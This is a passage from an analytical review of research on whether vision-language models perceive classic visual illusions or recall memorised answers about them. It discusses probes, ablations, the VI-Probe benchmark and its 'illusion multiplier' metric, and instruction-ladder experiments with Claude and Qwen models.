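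The VLMs' slant estimates hardly changed with the picture, and most were one of a few values, such as 0 or 45 degrees. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller relative of the model in the dot study, gave three different answers to 400 pictures. Yet a linear probe estimated the slant from the image tokens entering its language model with an R² of 0.828 and an average error of 14.5 degrees. After further training on slant, the model's own average error fell from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees, and it gave 171 different answers.

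Zhang and colleagues also replaced each of the model's 576 language-model attention heads with its average output, one at a time. None of these ablations made the estimates vary smoothly with the slant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language model fails to express information that the encoder represents, and suggest that it may fall back on default values when a picture contains few familiar cues. This failure to use the evidence doesn't resemble the human error.

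Qwen2.5-VL-32B may be doing the same with the dots. Suppose its average answer, counted from the top, is a + b × (correct dot). If b = 0 and a = 5.22, the model gives a default answer regardless of the line. If b = 1 and a = 4.22, its answer shifts with the line but is about four places too low. Both cases give 5.22 when the correct dot is 1, so repeating the original drawing cannot distinguish them.

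### Controls for the dot experiment

Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested behaviour with one drawing at one angle, and recommend new drawings in which the correct dot is in the middle of the column. With a rising line that points to the sixth dot, the model should choose a lower dot if it tends to flatten the line, the sixth if it prefers the middle, and the fifth from whichever end it counts if it habitually answers "5". The 68 drawings for the probes already cover 17 angles, so asking the model about them would be an easy start.

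The researchers note other limitations. They analysed the internals of only one model, and the results for commercial models cover only the default web versions of May 2026. The spread of the 7B model's answers comes from a single run. Human variation reflects differences between people, while the models' variation comes from random sampling. The figure may have been in some commercial models' training data, although none of them could name it.

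A follow-up by the lead author, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026), includes some of the missing controls, though for other figures. It uses new drawings of 25 illusions, each with a version that reverses the inducing elements and another that removes them. For illusions in which one of two sides looks larger or lighter, reversal distinguishes an illusion from a preference for one side, because if a model always outputs "top", its answer will match the illusion in only one of the two versions.

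One of the 25 figures, the Poggendorff illusion, also involves extending a slanted line, which passes behind a bar and seems to continue in the wrong place. Of the answers in which Claude Haiku 5.5 named a side, 87 percent matched the side people report when the model answered directly, but almost none did when it could reason first. Across all the illusions, the share of illusion answers fell to 13 percent or less in both Claude models that Watanabe tested when the question asked what was physically true. It would be worth asking Qwen2.5-VL-32B which dot the line actually hits, without the opening request for a visual impression.

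If the model's answers did follow the line with a consistent downward error, activation patching could show where the error arises. A researcher could run the model on two drawings, one with a line pointing to the third dot and one to the ninth, and copy the activations at the answer position from one run to the other around layer 40. If the answer moved by about six dots, that position would already carry information about where the line points, and the model would use it. The researcher could then switch off attention heads in later layers. If the correct dot remained the top candidate, those heads would be part of the mechanism that replaces it with the wrong one.

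## Telling a seen illusion from a remembered one

The Watanabe Illusion is obscure, but most tests use famous figures such as the Müller-Lyer lines and the Ebbinghaus circles, whose standard explanation is that the two targets look unequal but are equal. A VLM that has learned this can answer the two likely questions without comparing the targets. Asked whether the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, it answers yes and seems to see through the illusion. Asked which line looks longer, it names the one with arrowtails and seems to share the illusion. *IllusionBench*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, says that leading VLMs have already learned the classical illusions, and it introduces a new benchmark partly for that reason.

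A researcher can expose a memorised answer by altering the figure until that answer is false.

### Illusions reported where there are none

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, redrew ten famous figures so that they no longer contained an illusion. In his Müller-Lyer drawing, one shaft really was much longer than the other. He replaced the ambiguous duck-rabbit drawing with an ordinary duck. He called these pictures illusion-illusions because only a viewer who mistakes them for the famous figures would suspect an illusion. He also drew simple controls, such as a single triangle for the Kanizsa figure.

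Ullman showed the pictures to eight VLMs. The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognised the real illusions but also reported most of the illusion-illusions as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they reported nearly all of the illusion-illusions as illusions. They also described some of the controls as illusions. The added phrase hardly changed the other five models' answers, but those models did poorly on all the pictures.

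Ullman concludes that a model that fails on the altered figure probably didn't process the original as a person would either. His evidence was limited, since he used one set of drawings, scored the free-form answers himself and tested no people.

In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) used fixed answer options and tested 52 people on a subset of the images. Each image came with two questions, such as which circle is bigger and which appears bigger. On 28 real illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for people. The researchers then took the 21 illusions GPT-4o had answered correctly and changed them so that the targets really differed. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 3 of these versions. For 17, it correctly said which target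 appeared bigger, longer or lighter but got the physical fact wrong. Claude 3.5 made the same error on 16 of 17. The people made no errors on these versions.

Claude 3.5 also made this error on 15 of 17 control images, in which the inducing elements were missing but the targets still differed, so a famous figure wasn't necessary for the error. The wording of the question about physical facts may have contributed. It called for an answer regardless of how the figure appeared, which suggests that appearance and fact differ, much as Ullman's added phrase does. GPT-4o made the error on 8 of 21 controls, so the inducing elements mattered more for that model.

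Recall errors also occur with pictures unrelated to illusions. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five VLMs were asked whether a picture showed an animal with four legs. They were right about every original picture but only 25 percent of the altered ones, which included a puma with five legs. *CounterCount* (2026) reports a smaller drop for 16 VLMs, from 91.6 percent on normal images to 49.5 percent on altered ones, and most of the wrong answers were the usual count. Redirecting the models' attention to the parts they had to count moved their answers towards the number shown in the picture. The models therefore had some of the visual evidence but gave it too little weight.

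### Four versions of each figure in VI-Probe

Errors on altered figures could also come from poor eyesight, so to speak: a model that can't detect a difference in size will call the targets equal whether or not it recognises the figure. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* introduces VI-Probe, a test that tries to separate the two causes. It covers 27 classic illusions, with four main versions of each. For a size illusion, they are:

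- **Original illusion:** The targets are equal and the inducing elements are present.
- **Perturbed illusion:** The inducing elements are present, but the targets really differ.
- **Original control:** The targets are equal and the inducing elements are missing.
- **Perturbed control:** The targets differ and the inducing elements are missing.

The model answers two opposite questions about each image, such as whether the targets are the same and whether they are different. It gets credit only if both answers are right, so a model that always answers "no" gets none.

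The researchers summarise the four accuracies in an "illusion multiplier":

R = |A_original − A_perturbed| / (|C_original − C_perturbed| + 0.001)

Here A is accuracy on the illusions and C is accuracy on the controls, both as fractions. The small constant prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72 to 4.45 percent on the illusions and from 96.55 to 52.24 percent on the controls, so

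R = 0.8727 / (0.4431 + 0.001) = 1.97

Changing the targets therefore lowered GPT-5's accuracy about twice as much when the inducing elements were present. GPT-5 answered "same" almost every time on the illusions, although its average accuracy of 48 percent looks like guessing.

The table shows six of the 15 models. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the original and then the perturbed images.

| Model | Illusions | Controls | R |
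|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7; 4.5 | 96.6; 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5; 20.9 | 92.1; 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9; 27.6 | 89.0; 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5; 50.7 | 83.8; 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0; 23.9 | 88.3; 19.1 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4; 14.1 | 74.5; 10.7 | 0.13 |

The researchers interpret a value above 1 as memory overriding the picture and a value near 1 as competition between the two. They usually take a value below 1 as a sign of weak visual processing, because the model fails about as badly, or worse, without a famous figure to remember.

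There is good evidence that GPT-5 relies on recall. It detected about half of the real differences in plain figures and almost none in famous ones. It also gave its usual answer when only the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure remained, but this result is not decisive because the fins mark out two equal gaps, which a model forced to answer yes or no might reasonably compare.

### What R leaves out

R compresses four numbers into one, and very different respondents can get the same value. The table gives some invented examples.

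| Respondent | Illusions | Controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every image correctly | 100; 100 | 100; 100 | 0 |
| Says "same" to everything | 100; 0 | 100; 0 | about 1 |
| Says "same" only to famous figures | 100; 0 | 100; 100 | 1,000 |
| Sees a difference whenever inducing elements are present | 0; 100 | 100; 100 | 1,000 |

A perfect observer has an R below 1, like a model with weak vision. A respondent with a strong human-like illusion gets the same R as one that only recites, because the formula ignores whether accuracy rose or fell. For example, GPT-4o-mini has an R of 1.15 although its accuracy on size illusions was 47 points higher on the perturbed images than on the originals. An R near 1 could also come from a habit of answering "same", without any competition between memory and vision.

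Low starting accuracy also creates a floor effect. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right about 22.4 percent of the original illusions, so its accuracy could fall by at most 22.4 points. Its accuracy on the controls fell by 63.8 points. Even if the model had recited "same" for every perturbed illusion and scored zero, its R would have been only 0.35. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the highest R that a fall in accuracy could produce was 0.88. These models couldn't have shown the pattern that the researchers attribute to memory, so their low R values are little evidence that they weren't relying on memory.

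The smallest Qwen model also gave the same answer to opposite questions in 47 percent of pairs across the wider set of images. Some of its errors must therefore come from how it handles the words, although the scoring counts them as failures to judge the picture.

The controls are better evidence of a weakness unrelated to famous figures. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got only 19 percent of the perturbed controls right, so it usually missed real differences between plain targets. This doesn't show that its vision was at fault, since Watanabe and colleagues' probes could accurately read a line's angle from the same model's encoder. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* also includes plots in which the embeddings of the 3B and 72B models clearly separate images by perturbation strength. The paper uses these plots to check its images, but the plots also suggest that the models encode the change at some stage.

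An experiment with prompts supports the same conclusion. The researchers told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the targets using only what was visible. On size figures without inducing elements, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 55.7 percent when the targets really differed and stayed at 100 percent when they were equal. Changing the instructions wouldn't remove a limit in the encoder. The gain was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from 12.7 to 17.9 percent.

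The two conclusions about Qwen2.5-VL-32B are therefore compatible. An encoder can represent the angle of one line well while the language model compares two lengths badly, and "visual processing" in VI-Probe covers both steps. The tasks also differ, since the probes estimated a single slant in simple drawings and VI-Probe tests comparisons of size, colour and straightness. Fitting probes to VI-Probe's control images would show whether the encoder represents the differences that the model's answers miss.

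With the same prompt, GPT-5's accuracy on perturbed size illusions rose from 2.0 to 66.0 percent, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 98.4 to 14.1 percent. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 can see the differences once the prompt suppresses its memory. The numbers don't support this, because the model now rejected "same" at least as readily for the originals, where the targets are equal, as for the perturbed versions, where they are unequal. It remained 100 percent correct on the controls with equal targets.

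With this prompt, GPT-5 called equal targets different only when inducing elements surrounded them, as a person would. The prompt's request for a judgement based on "direct visual perception" may have moved the model from reciting the physical fact to describing the appearance. Alternatively, the model may have seen an illusion. VI-Probe can't distinguish these explanations because its questions are about whether the targets differ, not which one looks larger.

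Altering the image can help a model considerably. In a competition entry based on similar questions, *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 90.48 percent on 630 images with Claude Opus 4.6, using image processing, special prompts and a majority vote over five answers. For many figures, the image processing did most of the comparing. To test whether two circles were equal, it removed their surroundings and laid a mirror image of one over the other, so the model only had to look for a ring at the edge. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would judge the original figures.

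### Eight instructions and a reversed figure

Watanabe's follow-up to the dot study used separate questions about appearance and physical fact. It included normal, reversed and control versions of 25 illusions. Each version had four drawings with different colours, sizes and positions, which made 300 images. Every image came with eight kinds of instruction, which Watanabe calls an instruction ladder. The table shows them for the Müller-Lyer figure.

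| Instruction | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| False fact | The line that should look shorter is in fact slightly longer; even so, which looks longer? |
| Neutral | Which line looks longer? |
| Warning | The same question, with advice not to be fooled by appearances |
| Physical fact | Which line is actually longer? |
| Illusion | A statement that the figure is an illusion, then the question about appearance |
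| Kind | A statement that it is an illusion of length, then the same question |
| Name | The name of the illusion, then the same question |
| Truth | The lines are the same length; even so, which looks longer? |

Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking (extra reasoning before the answer) off and on. Each instruction had three wordings, and the models answered each combination 16 times, for 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers in each of the four settings and 460,800 in total.

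For the 13 figures that compare two sides or directions, the measure is

D = n_illusion / (n_illusion + n_other)

where n_illusion counts the answers that name the side people see as larger, lighter and so on, and n_other counts those that name the opposite side. "Same" answers don't count. Suppose the illusion favours the top line in the normal version and the bottom line in the reversed one, and a model sees each version 50 times. If it always answers "top", it names the illusion side 50 times and the other side 50 times, so D = 0.5. If it answers "top" 40 times and "same" 10 times in the normal version, then "bottom" 30 times, "top" 10 times and "same" 10 times in the reversed one, D = 70 / 80 = 0.875.

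The other 12 figures have yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. Reversing the inducing elements doesn't change the expected answer, so Watanabe compares the figure with its control:

Δ = share of illusion answers on the illusions − share on the controls

A model that reports movement in 90 percent of the illusions and 20 percent of the controls has a Δ of 0.7. One that reports it in 95 percent of both has a Δ of 0, because its answer doesn't depend on the elements that cause the effect.

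### Answers that survived the truth

The table shows the results for the four settings. Illusion answers cover all 25 figures, while D is an average over the figures with two sides.

| | Haiku | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers to the physical question | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers after the truth | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| D, neutral question | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
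| D, after the truth | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Stimulus-driven figures after the truth | 6 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

The illusion answers returned when the question was about appearance. Among the appearance questions, only the warning reduced them; stating the truth first or naming the illusion did not.

The high share of illusion answers after the truth is not reliable by itself, because the words "even so" suggest that an answer other than "same" is expected. D is more informative. Sonnet with thinking chose the illusion side in 85 percent of the answers that named a side (95 percent confidence interval 74 to 96). For eight figures, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and simultaneous-contrast figures, at least 98 percent of these answers followed the inducing elements, but for the Ponzo, Jastrow and vertical-horizontal figures they were split almost evenly.

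Watanabe calls an effect stimulus-driven when the entire confidence interval is above 0.5 for D or above 0 for Δ. By this standard, 16 of the 25 illusions were stimulus-driven for Sonnet with thinking after it had read the truth. This label is broader than the sense of "stimulus-driven" used so far, which covers only errors that arise in processing the input. A model could also produce a D of 1 by remembering that the line with arrowtails looks longer and checking which line has them.

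The models gave the illusion answer for five figures whether or not the version shown should have caused an illusion. They called the Fraser spiral a spiral even when the drawing lacked the twisted elements that make its circles look like one. They reported movement in altered versions of the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, though people see those versions as still. They reported a triangle in 90 to 100 percent of their answers about a Kanizsa figure whose discs faced outwards. Haiku reported rotation in the control version of the rotating snakes and chose the same direction whichever way the pattern ran.

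These answers probably come from recognising the figure. In a check before the main experiment, the illusion and its typical answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the models replied. But a Δ of 0 doesn't rule out that an illusion also affected the answers. If a model already says "yes" to 99 percent of the controls, the real figure can hardly raise the share of "yes" answers.

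A Δ well above 0 is also ambiguous. The control for the Hering figure lacks the radiating lines that make the figure recognisable. A model could therefore have a high Δ because it recognised the figure and output the memorised fact that its straight lines look curved, without representing those lines as curved.

### Persistence and cognitive impenetrability

People still see the Müller-Lyer illusion after measuring the lines. Pylyshyn's account of vision in *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999) centers on the claim that early vision is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that what it computes doesn't depend on what a person knows, expects or wants. If knowledge could reach early vision, learning that the lines are equal should make them look equal. Pylyshyn was opposing Helmholtz's view of perception as unconscious inference, which the psychologist Jerome Bruner helped revive in the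 1950s.

Psychologists disputed how widely this applies. The commentary *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999) points out that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one most knowledge-based theories address. In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl later defended a divide between seeing and thinking against many studies claiming that beliefs, desires and language change what people see.

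Like people, Claude keeps giving the illusory answer after being told the truth. Some evidence suggests that the picture itself produces this effect. The drawings were new, and the answers switched sides when the inducing elements did. When Sonnet was falsely told that one side was slightly larger, it usually named that side on control images, but on the illusions it usually named the side that people see as larger, even though this contradicted what it had been told.

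However, a question about how something looks has a different correct answer from a question about what it is. Someone who had only read about the Müller-Lyer illusion could be told that the lines are equal and still sensibly answer that the one with arrowtails looks longer. When people keep giving that answer after learning the truth, it is evidence of perception rather than belief because they are reporting an experience that their knowledge doesn't change. But a model that has learned how people describe these figures would be expected to give the same answer from knowledge alone. Watanabe accepts that the data can't separate the two explanations.

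The effect of thinking makes it more likely that the models relied on learned descriptions of the illusions, at least for Haiku. Haiku's side answers hardly followed the inducing elements without thinking (D = 0.54), but did with thinking (D = 0.79). If the picture had distorted its estimate of length or brightness, its answers without thinking should have followed them too. Reasoning gives a model time to identify the figure and work out which side is supposed to look larger. It could also help the model use details of the image, so the difference isn't conclusive. Sonnet's direction was fairly clear without thinking, which makes an effect of the stimulus more plausible for Sonnet than for Haiku.

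The rotating snakes raise the same question. In 99 percent of its side answers, Sonnet with thinking named the direction predicted by the order of light and dark elements. But it also reported rotation in the control, so it may have applied a rule about that order.

In Watanabe's test, Sonnet almost never gave the illusory answer when asked about the physical facts, and this is hard to interpret too. People in Shinozaki and colleagues' experiment got the physical fact wrong for 37.5 percent of the real illusions, even though the instructions separated fact from appearance. Either Sonnet compares the targets accurately despite the inducing elements, or it recognises the figure and repeats the learned fact that the targets are equal.

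Watanabe tested whether the models could detect real differences of 10 percent, but only in the control drawings. Sonnet and Haiku with thinking were right at least 99 percent of the time. Ullman and VI-Probe used illusion images with a real difference to detect recitation, but the ladder has no such images. Adding them would separate the explanations for the physical question, because a recited answer would still be "same".

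For the question about appearance, the size of the effect would be more revealing than its direction, because textbooks include the fact that the line with arrowtails looks longer, but rarely by how much. A researcher could measure the model's point of subjective equality (the difference in length at which the two lines seem equal) at several fin angles, as Zeman and colleagues did with HMAX. If that point changed with the angle as it does for people, a memorised sentence would be a poor explanation for the model's answers. Watanabe's drawing program could draw the test figures, since it already takes the length and angle of the fins as settings.

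### What answers can say about layers

Behavioural tests can show whether an answer depends on the inducing elements, how well known the figure is or the wording of the question, but they don't identify the layer responsible for an error. A D of 1 for simultaneous contrast could come from filters in the vision encoder that subtract the surround, from a comparison in the middle of the language model, or from a remembered rule applied just before the answer, and the model's answer would be worded the same way in all three cases.

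Rewording the question can help slightly in locating where the answer changes. In a VLM whose encoder processes the image without the question, the encoder's output is the same for every question. If a different question removes the illusion answer, as it did for Claude, the answer in such a model must change after the encoder. That still doesn't show where the illusion answer came from, because the language model may correct a distortion from the encoder for one question and report it for the other.

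Dresp-Langley (1999) raised a similar difficulty for Pylyshyn's theory. She argued that researchers can only infer what happens at the early stages of vision from evidence collected after perception, so they can't obtain unambiguous evidence that knowledge affects those stages. This objection mostly doesn't apply to open neural networks, because researchers can record and change their early layers directly. It does apply to the models in the ladder, because Anthropic hasn't published their weights. The clearest behavioural evidence of an illusion that follows the stimulus therefore comes from Claude, while the layer-by-layer evidence comes from Qwen models, whose answers are much harder to tell apart from habit.
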